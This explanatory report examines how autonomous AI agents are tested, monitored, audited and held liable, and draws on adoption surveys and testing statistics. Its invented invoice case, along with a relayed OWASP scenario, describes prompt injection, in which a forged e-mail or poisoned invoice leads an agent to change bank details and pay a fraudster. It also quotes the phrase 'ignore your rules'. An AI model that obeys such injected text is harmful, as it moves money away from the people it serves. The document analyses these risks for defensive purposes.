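# Oversight of autonomous AI agents in use: testing, audit and liability

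## AI agents in use and the ways of overseeing them

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions through software tools, with limited human input. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and pay bills, and individuals use them to shop or book travel. An agent is built around an AI model, usually a large language model (a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and produces text in reply). Other software passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment system, and returns the results to the model. Because an agent acts as well as advises, a mistake can move money or delete a record before anyone has checked the agent's work. Overseeing agents means looking for such mistakes before release, catching them during use, letting outsiders examine the system and deciding who pays for any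 harm.

### What counts as an agent

Researchers disagree about where agents begin. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which lets in a thermostat. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed something narrower for their catalogue of 30 commercial products, and they required four properties together:

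- Autonomy: the system makes consequential decisions without continuous input from a user.
- Complex goals: it takes a high-level objective and breaks it into steps. In practice the researchers looked for at least three tool calls in a row without help.
- Action on an environment: it changes something outside the conversation, which in practice means write access to a computer and a choice of tools.
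- Generality: it copes with vague instructions and adapts to new, related tasks.

A chatbot that explains how to change a supplier's bank details lacks the third property. If its explanation is wrong, harm follows only when a person acts on it, whereas an agent can cause the harm directly. Microsoft says agents seldom fail by producing bad output and more often fail by producing bad outcomes. A single product can do both jobs, though. Staufer and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Agent answers questions and acts independently on websites in the same window, so users may not foresee which request will have real consequences.

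Fixed automation differs in another way. A script that compares each invoice with a purchase order and pays when the two match acts on the world all day with no human input, and it may handle more money than any agent. But a programmer wrote down every step. No e-mail can talk the script into a new one, because it does not interpret prose. (A fraudster who alters the stored account number still defeats it.)

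An agent that handles only invoices has generality if it can take an instruction like "keep our suppliers paid" and work out whether to answer a query, correct a record or schedule a payment. Staufer and colleagues would still have left it out of their catalogue, which they limited to general-purpose products to keep its scope manageable.

According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, US federal agencies now write "super intelligence (SI)" instead of "AI", following an executive order of 29 September 2026 that applies the new name to the same technologies. However, Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still use the old term.

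### Five levels of autonomy

Scales of automation are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. The most widely used scale for agents comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which designers let an agent operate without its user's involvement. It names each level after the role left to the user.

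| Level | User's role | Everyday example | What the user can still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Operator | A mail program drafts a reply when a clerk presses a button | Plan the work; start or approve every action |
| L2 | Collaborator | A traveller and an agent plan a trip in a shared document and divide the bookings | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any point |
| L3 | Consultant | An agent compares office leases and asks the tenant whether rent or location matters more | Answer questions and request changes |
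| L4 | Approver | An agent fills the weekly grocery basket and asks only before paying | Approve or refuse certain actions; supply a missing password |
| L5 | Observer | An agent answers a shop's e-mail overnight | Read the log; switch the agent off |

L3 and L4 are easy to confuse because the agent asks the user questions at both. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference by following one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, through all five levels. At L3, the agent may ask what format the user wants. At L4, it has already chosen a casual, bullet-pointed document and asks the user to approve or reject that choice.

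An agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. A simple agent that runs calculations unattended all day has high autonomy, but it can do far less damage than an L3 agent with access to a bank account, so the level alone is not enough to judge the risk. The same product can also operate at several levels. Staufer and colleagues found that people set up agents on business platforms at L1 or L2, but that the finished agents often run at L3 to L5, where an incoming e-mail is enough to start them. A statement about a product's autonomy therefore means little unless it specifies the set-up.

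Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system, so an L4 agent may get its approvals from software, and the label alone does not guarantee a human check. L5 is also a weaker notion than "fully autonomous" in some other scales. It requires only that the user of a particular agent, on a particular task, can do no more than watch the agent and shut it down. One scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, reserves full autonomy for a system that performs all tasks without oversight or control. The compendium repeats the view that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Staufer and colleagues place several products at L5.

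### From developer to third party

Several parties stand between a model and the person whom its mistake hurts, and each knows something that the others do not.

The developer trains the model, sees how it behaves in the developer's own tests, and can retrain or restrict it for every customer at once. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular workplace. The vendor builds the model into a product and sells that product. The vendor chooses the available tools, standing instructions and default safeguards, but usually depends on the developer for information about the model's limits.

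The deployer, which puts the agent to work, decides what the agent may open, change or spend. It alone knows its own suppliers, systems and habits, but it cannot inspect the model. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to assemble their own agents, illustrates this split. The product selects the model automatically, while the customer fills in templates and decides which actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues conclude that neither side fully controls the other's contribution or can see into it.

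The deployer's employee sees whatever the deployer has arranged, which may be a request for approval or nothing, and can refuse or raise an alarm only if the deployer's arrangement allows it. A third party, meaning someone affected who has no contract with the deployer, vendor or developer, usually sees only the result and cannot change anything. They may not know that an agent was involved, since most products in the Index have no documented practice of disclosing it.

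One company can hold more than one of these positions. OpenAI develops the model behind ChatGPT Agent and also sells the product. A bank that uses a developer's model to build an agent for its own staff is a deployer, because it does not sell it, but it also does the vendor's work and knows how the parts fit together.

Different parties are best placed to fix different faults. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a developer can stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than each downstream company could. A developer can do much less about a deployer that gives an agent access to both the supplier list and the bank account.

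### The $80,000 payment

An invented case shows how such access turns into a loss.

1. A manufacturer buys an invoice agent and connects it to the accounts mailbox, the supplier records and the payment system. It runs the agent at L4: an employee must approve any payment that has no matching purchase order.
2. A regular supplier delivers goods and sends a genuine invoice for $80,000.
3. A fraudster writes to the mailbox in the supplier's name, announces a change of bank and gives a new account number.
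4. The agent reads the forged e-mail and replaces the account number in the supplier's record.
5. The invoice matches its purchase order, so the agent needs no approval. It pays $80,000 into the fraudster's account.
6. The action log now holds an e-mail, an updated record, a matching invoice and a payment, all apparently in order. Two weeks later the supplier asks for its money.

One third party here is a subcontractor that the supplier cannot pay until the $80,000 arrives. The supplier itself doesn't count as a third party because it has a contract with the manufacturer.

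Fraudsters used this trick on human clerks long before agents existed. Payables fraud often starts with one fake supplier request, according to PYMNTS's *Accounts Payable Fraud in the Age of AI*, a November 2026 survey of 150 US finance executives produced with a payments vendor. Accountants traditionally guard against such fraud by dividing the work, so that whoever changes an account number cannot also release the payment. PYMNTS warns in *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* that an agent able to create vendors, approve invoices and release payments undoes that division. Steps 4 and 5 illustrate this danger, since one deception was enough for both.

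The forged e-mail is in effect a prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It contains no crude command such as "ignore your rules", only a false statement about a bank, but that statement works as a request to change a record from someone with no authority to make one. OpenAI reports in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. A filter that searches for suspicious commands would probably let this e-mail through.

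The classification affects which incidents officials count. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the US standards agency wrote with two security agencies, defines an "SI control incident" as significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's limits or controls. It treats actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, so the $80,000 payment would not count. If the same agent had sent the same sum to an account it chose itself, with no fraudster involved, the payment could count.

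### Five forms of oversight

Testing, monitoring, audit, certification and liability all bear on the case, at different moments and in different hands.

| Form | When | Who | What it can do about the $80,000 | What it cannot do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Before release and after changes | Developer, vendor, deployer or testers they invite | Reveal how often the agent accepts forged bank details, so that someone can fix it or withhold access | Try every forgery that a fraudster might write |
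| Monitoring | During use | Employees, or software that watches the agent | Hold a payment to an account that changed the day before | Help when nobody looks until the money has gone |
| Audit | At intervals or after an incident | An independent examiner | Find that one agent could both change an account and pay into it | Watch each payment as it happens |
| Certification | After an examination | A recognised body | Tell a buyer that the product or company met a standard on that date | Vouch for access that the deployer added later |
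| Liability | After harm | Courts and regulators, or the parties in a settlement | Shift the loss to another party and give it a reason to prevent the next one | Stop the transfer |

Some forms of oversight are easy to confuse. If the manufacturer sends a fake e-mail to an agent already in use, that is still testing, because the manufacturer chose the task. An action log can be used for monitoring, if a person or a program reads it in time to stop or correct something, or for an audit, if an examiner reads it months later. An auditor may run tests, but a vendor's own test report is not an audit, because the vendor is not independent.

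Certification makes the result of an examination public, but that result can become outdated. Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that states the highest autonomy level at which an agent may run, given its model, tools and surroundings. A change in any of these can invalidate the certificate. For example, a certificate for an agent that only reads invoices would need renewal once the manufacturer lets it edit supplier records. Without this condition, a vendor could keep displaying a certificate that no longer reflected the agent's risk.

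None of the five replaces another. In an invented example, an agent rejects 99 of every 100 forged e-mails in testing, and the manufacturer receives 200 such e-mails a year. About two would get through, and if each diverted an $80,000 payment, the manufacturer would lose $160,000. The actual loss may be higher, because fraudsters repeat whatever works. OpenAI has written that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025).

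An agent's performance also depends on where it is used. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how the developer Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, which lost money. A later version, with better models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. But the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*.

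Monitoring could catch some of what testing misses, but recording a failure does not undo the harm. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from five countries describe an attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's broad access to approve payments. Because the actions run under a trusted identity, they look legitimate in the logs, which delays discovery.

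An employee who caught half of the forgeries that got past the agent would prevent one of the two yearly losses, but employees may catch fewer if they rely on the agent's account of events. Auth0, a login-software company, relays a scenario from the software-security foundation OWASP in which an agent reads a poisoned invoice and recommends an urgent payment to the attacker. A finance manager trusts the agent's explanation and approves the payment, so the same forgery gets past both checks. Calling the supplier on the number already on file avoids this weakness.

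Liability alone could lead to all the testing and monitoring that is worthwhile only if whoever must pay for a loss can be found, has the money and could have prevented the harm. Here the fraudster has vanished, and the developer, vendor and deployer each controlled only part of what went wrong; which of them the law makes pay is a separate matter. The harm must also be one that money can repair. If the subcontractor went out of business while waiting, a settlement a year later would compensate its owner but would not reopen the firm.

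## How fast agents are spreading and whether oversight lags

Surveys of companies often reach the same conclusion: agents are arriving faster than the means to oversee them. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) put it in the title of a September press release, which announced that the implementation of autonomous AI "outpaces oversight". Written out as an argument, the claim has three premises:

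1. Agents are spreading fast.
2. Arrangements for testing, audit and liability grow more slowly.
3. The difference raises the harm that nobody prevents and nobody compensates.

Testing the first premise requires a count of agents in use on at least two dates. The second requires the same for controls, and the third requires records of losses. The first two could be true without the third, for example if companies gave most new agents work in which mistakes do little harm.

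### Agents in companies

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Of the respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their company was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% in 2025. Among respondents from smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%.

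McKinsey defined agents as systems that are built on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), act in the real world, and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. The invoice agent in the payment example would meet this definition. "Scaling" is the stage after experimenting and piloting.

Most of the growth seems to have happened inside large companies that already had agents. The share of respondents at large companies who reported no agents fell only from 30% to 27%, while the share still experimenting fell from 25% to 16%. Agents also remain confined to parts of each business. No more than about 12% of all respondents reported scaling them in any single function. The large-company figures come from 595 respondents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the 13-point rise is unlikely to be due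 to sampling error.

The US Census Bureau asks a broader question of a much wider range of firms. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of US firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the share to 32%. The survey received about 117,000 responses, although only about one business in ten replied. Use had risen to 19.8% of firms by 3 May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

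These Census figures don't separate agents from other AI, so a bakery that drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as a manufacturer whose agent pays suppliers. But any firm that uses agents also uses AI, so if respondents answered accurately, at most about a fifth of US firms used agents in May.

The true share may be well below that. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its training programme for small businesses in August 2026, and 86% used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Only 18% of those AI users used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). Owners who sought out a business course are hardly typical, but the gap shows why no "AI adoption" figure should be read as a count of agents.

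### Agents in private hands

Consumer agents have spread faster than these figures show for companies. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. More than 10 million people there set up accounts within a month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). Meta's chief executive told investors that about a quarter of users engage with it daily, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. That would mean some 2.5 million people a day. Shopping is the most common use, which means many of these agents handle money.

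OpenAI has published no comparable number for Dots, its personal agents. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan on 2 December and disclosed at the same briefing that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT. Most of those customers may never turn on a Dot, so the figure does not show how many people use the agents.

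Consumer surveys can also mislead by counting systems too narrow to meet some definitions of an agent. EY (2026) found in March that 16% of people across 23 markets had used AI that acted on their behalf in the previous six months. The breakdown in Metro Atlanta CEO's *EY Survey* (2026) includes the 10% who had let an agent buy something for them and the 9% who had used a self-driving vehicle or taxi. A driverless taxi is highly autonomous but lacks the generality that the AI Agent Index requires of an agent, since it cannot switch from driving to booking a hotel.

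### Why the figures differ

Estimates of adoption from some surveys differ even for AI in general. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares three US surveys from late 2025 with estimates ranging from 18% to 78%. The table shows these estimates beside the figures for agents.

| Source | What the figure counts | Who answered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
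| Tinkoff and colleagues | Agents at the scaling stage in at least one function | People at companies with over $1 billion in revenue | 40% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | The same | People at smaller companies | 22% |
| Bonney and colleagues | Any AI in any business function | US firms of all sizes | 18% of firms; 32% weighted by employment |
| Allen, from a survey of workers | Generative AI at work | Individuals | 41% of the workforce |
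| Allen, from a survey of executives | Any AI | Senior leaders of US firms | 78%, weighted by employment |
| Global News | Muse accounts | Meta's own count | Over 10 million |

Adoption estimates differ in large part because some count firms and others count workers or tasks. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ over half of all workers. Consider an economy with 99 firms of ten workers each and one firm of 990. If only the large firm uses AI, 1% of firms use it, but half of all workers are employed by a firm that does. If 99 of the large firm's workers use it themselves, that is 5% of all workers, and if they use it for a tenth of their tasks, that is about 0.5% of all tasks.

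The wording of survey questions matters almost as much. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and it gave "virtual agents" as one example of AI. It then asked about use in any business function. Allen calculates that reported use in manufacturing jumped by 159% between the old series and the new one, so much of the boom that appears when the two are joined comes from the change in the question. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated from the old series that the employment-weighted share of businesses using AI had slipped by a percentage point, to 11%.

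Survey results also depend on who answers. The think tank EIG (2026) points out that workers may use AI without knowing it when a supplier has built it into ordinary software. Senior leaders know more about company policy, but Allen suspects that they may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. McKinsey's survey could have this bias because most of its respondents were executives or senior managers.

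With growth of 13 points in a year, agents are spreading through large companies much faster than electric motors or industrial robots spread through manufacturing, though the measures aren't equivalent. According to EIG, electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78% of capacity, and 60 years after the first industrial robot, only 12% of US manufacturing establishments had any. A company counts toward McKinsey's 40% once it scales agents in one function, which is a far lower bar than running most of its machinery on electricity.

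None of these surveys measures how much agents do, which would be the most useful number for oversight. One indirect sign comes from Michael Chui of McKinsey, who reports that the volume of text AI models process for businesses has grown faster than its price has fallen, and names software agents as one of the heavy uses. Agent use can therefore grow quickly even when few new companies adopt agents.

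Companies expect agents to become much more widely used. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 74% of respondents expected their companies to use agents at least moderately by 2027. In a later Deloitte survey of 501 US business leaders, 61% expected agents to run most of their processes with little or no human involvement by 2030, according to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). Meta plans enough capacity for Muse to serve more than a billion people within a few years. Executives have overestimated how quickly AI would change their companies before. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

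Premise 1 is therefore well supported for large companies and for consumers. For smaller companies, McKinsey's figures contradict it.

### Whether controls are falling behind

A Deloitte survey is often cited as evidence that oversight lags. Only 21% of the 3,235 business and IT leaders surveyed in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organisations' AI programmes, reported a mature model for governing agents. Deloitte's definition of maturity includes clear boundaries between decisions an agent may make and those that need human approval, live monitoring that flags odd behaviour, and logs of the full chain of an agent's actions. The manufacturer in the payment example had an approval rule and a log, but nothing that connected the changed account number with the payment that followed. Because respondents rated their own organisations, some companies with similar gaps may have called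 their governance mature.

There are two problems with using this figure to support premise 2. The first is that 21% is the share at one point in time, while the premise is about growth. If the share had been 10% a year earlier, mature governance would have roughly doubled while the scaling of agents at large companies rose by about half, so oversight would have been catching up.

The other difficulty is that a company with no agents does not need to govern them, so Deloitte's percentage does not show how many companies run agents without mature governance. Suppose that 21 of 100 companies have mature governance and 30 run agents. The number running agents without mature governance could be as low as nine, if all 21 are among the 30, or as high as 30, if none are.

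In a March poll, EY (2026) found that 78% of leaders thought AI adoption was outpacing their organisation's ability to manage the resulting business risks. The polling firm Atomik Research surveyed 500 leaders online, from director upwards, at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. Such companies probably adopt new tools earlier than hospitals or builders do. The question also concerned AI adoption in general, and EY's press release defines "autonomous AI" as systems that can perform any intellectual task at or above human level, which excludes agents that only process invoices. The poll is good evidence that leaders in large technology companies feel behind, but weak evidence of how far the oversight of agents lags across the economy.

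A newer EY survey avoids some of these problems because every respondent's organisation already used agents. Between 17 July and 19 August 2026, EY (2026), working with the research firm Oxford Economics, surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in 25 countries. In their organisations:

- 65% could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access.
- 52% monitored most or all of their agents live.
- 6% reported monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents.

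Oversight looks fairly common or almost absent depending on which figure a reader sees first. The 6% is so low partly because it counts only organisations that report all three capabilities, and EY notes that it does not show whether the controls work.

Policies are much more common than working controls. In an EY survey of 202 decision-makers at large US public companies, 98% reported having a formal AI governance policy, yet 26% could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems (Neely, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, 2026). Roughly half of the respondents whose companies were piloting or deploying agents had not updated their governance to cover them. In an IBM survey of more than 3,200 executives in Europe and the Middle East, 98% had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but only 37% said their governance was designed to scale with agents (IT-Online, *AI agents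 are testing corporate governance*, 2026).

EY and Deloitte sell advice on governance and IBM sells software for it, so all three gain customers when executives believe their controls are inadequate. (McKinsey sells help with adopting AI.) This interest can influence which questions a sponsor asks, how strictly it defines "mature" and which result it puts in the headline, though it does not make the answers false. Respondents have the opposite incentive, since few leaders like to admit they do not control their own systems. It is hard to know which bias is larger.

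The surveys also cover only part of premise 2, because they focus on controls inside companies and contain little about how fast independent audit or the law is developing. IBM did ask executives who should be liable when AI causes significant harm. 20% wanted the deployer and vendor to share the cost in proportion, 14% would put it on the vendor, and 19% wanted a regulatory framework that does not yet adequately exist. These are opinions about what the law should be, so they can't establish whether existing law leaves victims uncompensated, which is a legal question.

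Premise 2, that controls grow more slowly than agents, is plausible, and many people inside companies believe it. But to show it, someone would have to ask the same kind of company the same questions about both in successive years.

### Harm that nobody prevents or pays for

The third premise turns a difference in speed into a quantity of harm. That quantity has four parts:

*uncompensated harm = agent-hours × incidents per agent-hour × average loss × share of the loss that nobody repays*

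Suppose that AI agents work a combined one million hours in a year and cause two incidents per 100,000 hours. If each incident causes $80,000 in losses and victims never recover 40% of that money, the year's 20 incidents cause $1.6 million in losses, of which $640,000 is uncompensated. If hours double the next year and better testing halves the incident rate, uncompensated losses stay the same. If hours triple instead while the rate halves, they rise to $960,000. Harm can therefore stay level while agents spread rapidly, provided that the incident rate falls by the same factor as hours increase.

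Even the last term covers two kinds of loss, which a useful count would separate. In the payment example, the manufacturer may pay its supplier a second time and bear the $80,000 loss itself. Nobody has repaid the manufacturer, but it chose the agent and set its access. Most arguments about liability focus more on losses to people who had no say in those decisions, such as the subcontractor.

None of the company surveys reports incidents per agent-hour or the total of unpaid losses. What they report is how many organisations had at least one incident:

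- 99% of organisations in EY's December release had an agent issue or near miss in the past year that needed intervention. The figure includes wrong actions that someone or something blocked in time, and EY did not measure severity.
- Eight in ten executives in IBM's survey said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or top management, as IT-Online reports. IBM counted data exposures and security breaches along with agent failures.
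- Nearly half of respondents to a survey by OneTrust, a seller of governance software, reported at least one case of AI taking unapproved actions, according to Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026).
- 36% of the large US companies in EY's other survey had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects, as Neely relays. This comes closest to a measure of harm, but covers all AI.

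The percentage of companies with at least one incident rises with the number of agents they use, even if the agents get no worse. If each agent has a 1% chance of an incident in a year, independently of the others, a company with ten agents has about a 10% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and a company with 500 has a chance of more than 99%. One would therefore expect a near-universal figure like EY's from large organisations with many agents, whether each agent causes incidents rarely or often.

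EY found that, among organisations that reported an incorrect action by an agent, 77% of those with monitoring, detection and recovery had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others. EY warns that this is only a correlation. Better controls may explain the difference, but organisations that invest in recovery may also employ better engineers or give their agents easier work.

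Companies could work out some of the missing data from their own action logs, and insurers see some of the losses. But only 37% of the organisations in IBM's survey had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance. Premise 3 could well be true, but no published figure establishes it.

### Slow scaling as a form of caution

A defender of current practice can accept most of these numbers and still reject the conclusion that oversight lags. On this view, a company that keeps its agents in a pilot, or lets them read invoices but not pay them, is already exercising very effective oversight. Withholding access to the payment system would have prevented the $80,000 loss more reliably than any monitor. Weak governance and slow scaling would then be parts of the same decision, and the supposed gap would be partly self-correcting because companies that cannot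 control agents do not give them much to do.

There is good evidence that some companies behave this way. News Anyway reported that 70% of US leaders in a Deloitte survey named an inability to trust and govern agents as a barrier to scaling them. It also reported that 42% of organisations were still testing small numbers of agents, and that many of those that had scaled used them for low-risk work. Fortune (2025) reported similar caution in an earlier survey, from July 2025, in which only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core business processes. That survey's two sponsors sell automation and computing services, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust. In EY's December survey, 83% of organisations used agents for low-risk internal tasks such as searching documents, but only 21% let them initiate financial transactions.

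Formal reviews slow projects down too. OneTrust found that governance requirements delayed, paused or complicated agent projects more often than any other type of AI initiative. In EY's September survey of large US companies, 92% of those that put deployments through a formal assurance review found problems. According to Neely, the reviews then changed decisions about deployment.

But companies also move slowly for reasons unrelated to safety. The leaders in Deloitte's US survey cited poor data (72%) slightly more often than trust and governance, and the cost and difficulty of integration (67%) slightly less often. In McKinsey's survey, about one respondent in ten said cost had limited their organisation's use of agents. A company that waits only because agents are expensive will adopt them when they get cheaper, even if its controls aren't ready.

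In IBM's survey, 56% of executives said that when deployment gets ahead of governance, they continue within agreed risk limits, while a third said they delay deployment until governance is ready. Continuing within limits can be sensible if the limits hold, but 47% of the companies in EY's September survey said someone had bypassed governance to meet a deadline.

If the reply is right, organisations with weak controls should also keep agents away from money. EY's December survey allows a rough check. Of the organisations with monitoring, detection and recovery across most of their agents, 54% trusted agents to act on financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the others. This fits the reply, but very few organisations had the full set of controls. If the percentages apply to the full sample, about 57 organisations had the full set and trusted agents this much,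 while about 540 trusted them this much without it. Many of the 540 will have some controls, and trusting an agent is not the same as connecting it to a bank account. Still, even if most companies are cautious, the rest could be considerably exposed.

The reply is weakest for consumers. Some companies restrict Muse on their systems because of security concerns, but a person who sets it up at home has no compliance team to pilot it or refuse access. The vendor has to build in the safeguards. OpenAI, for example, requires users to confirm every payment a Dot makes through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment service.

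## Testing an agent before and after release

Vendors can test a safeguard, such as the payment confirmation on Dots, before release. Testers run the agent on chosen tasks, count the failures and fix what they can. How well that count predicts failures in later use depends on exactly what they ran and how closely their tasks resembled real ones.

### Model, product and deployment

A tester can run the model alone, the finished agent product, or the agent as one deployer has set it up. The table shows each kind of test applied to the forged e-mail in the payment example.

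| What the tester runs | Who usually can | A test with forged bank details | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Developer | Show the model the e-mail and ask whether it looks genuine | Tools and standing instructions |
| The agent product (model, tools and instructions) | Vendor | Put the e-mail in a dummy mailbox and see whether the agent changes a dummy supplier record | The customer's permissions, suppliers and rules |
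| The agent as deployed | Deployer | Send the e-mail to a copy of the manufacturer's own system | Anything that changes after the test |

A model's pass on the test is weak evidence that the product will handle the same e-mail correctly, because the test asks whether the e-mail is genuine, which hints at fraud. The agent in the product gets no such hint and reads the e-mail while following an instruction to keep supplier records up to date. The product's own test results are also a poor guide to how it will behave in a particular deployment. The vendor may have tested the agent with a setting that prompts a clerk to confirm every change of bank details, and the manufacturer may have switched that setting off to save time.

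Failures don't carry over reliably either. A model that accepts every forged e-mail causes no loss inside a product that cannot edit supplier records.

Staufer and colleagues argue that an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies all affect how safely it behaves, so documents that cover only the model may falsely reassure buyers and regulators. The deployer is often the only party that can run the last test in the table, even though it may know the least about testing AI.

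### Errors over many steps

Small error rates add up over a long job. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the job, an agent completes a *k*-step job with probability *p*^*k*. At 99% reliability per step, a 50-step job succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99^50). To complete 99% of such jobs, the agent could make only about one mistake in 5,000 steps.

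In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how long a job can be before an agent's success rate drops to a chosen level *s*. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the answer is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For a success rate of 50%, that is about 69 steps for an agent that is 99% reliable at each step and 693 steps for one that is 99.9% reliable. A short test would barely show the difference between the two agents.

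The formula assumes that reliability stays constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best of the seven small and medium-sized models tested made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

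The researchers then edited the transcripts to insert wrong totals. The more errors a transcript contained, the less accurate the next answers were. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. *p*^*k* overestimates the success rate of agents that show the effect and underestimates that of agents that catch their own mistakes.

Data on real tasks have not settled how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that this risk is constant for each minute the task would take a person. On that model, an agent that completes half of three-hour tasks should complete about 80% of one-hour tasks. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded instead that the risk falls as a task goes on.

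Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual data cannot support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. If 50 tasks never fail and 50 have a 10% chance of failing at each step, about 5% of all tasks fail at the first step. After ten steps, most of the hard tasks have failed and dropped out, so only about 2.6% of the remaining tasks fail at the next step, even though each remaining hard task still has a 10% chance of failing.

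*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls independent compounding a useful null model (a baseline for comparison) but says nobody has confirmed it as a law. The survey also reports signs that long jobs tend to go either fine or badly wrong, with no reliable way to predict which. A deployer can use *p*^*k* for a first estimate, but should test whole jobs before relying on that estimate.

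### What a clean set of tests proves

If the manufacturer runs *n* independent tests of whole jobs and sees no failures, it can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. With a failure rate of *q*, the chance that all *n* tests pass is (1 − *q*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect.

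After 300 clean tests, the manufacturer can rule out only failure rates above about 1%, which is 100 wrong payments in 10,000. To lower that bound to one wrong payment in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean tests, or roughly 47,000 tests if one fails. The tests don't show whether the true rate is far lower than the bound, or even zero.

The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm in a trial before trusting a count of zero. In the payment example, the log looked in order for two weeks. A tester who checked only that the invoice matched its purchase order would have recorded a pass.

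The mix of tests also matters. If 295 of the 300 tests used genuine invoices and five used forgeries, the manufacturer has only five tests of how its agent handles fraud. For five tests, the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 45% on the share of forgeries that succeed.

Repeating a test adds less information than the number of runs suggests. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. When a model attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. In the extreme case where repeated runs always have the same outcome, running 30 forgeries ten times each provides no more information than 30 tests, and the bound rises from 1% to about 10%.

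Repeating tests still helps to find agents that succeed only some of the time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general tasks, such as web research, and 26 airline customer-service tasks involving bookings and refunds. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, and made some of the agents' tools fail on purpose.

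To score consistency they used (2*r* − 1)², where *r* is the share of runs of a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Four successes in five runs give only 0.36. The researchers found:

- Consistency was low for all 15 models, so an agent that could do a task often failed at it on another run.
- Most agents coped well with broken tools, but rewording an instruction still changed the results of many of them.
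- Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose much faster.
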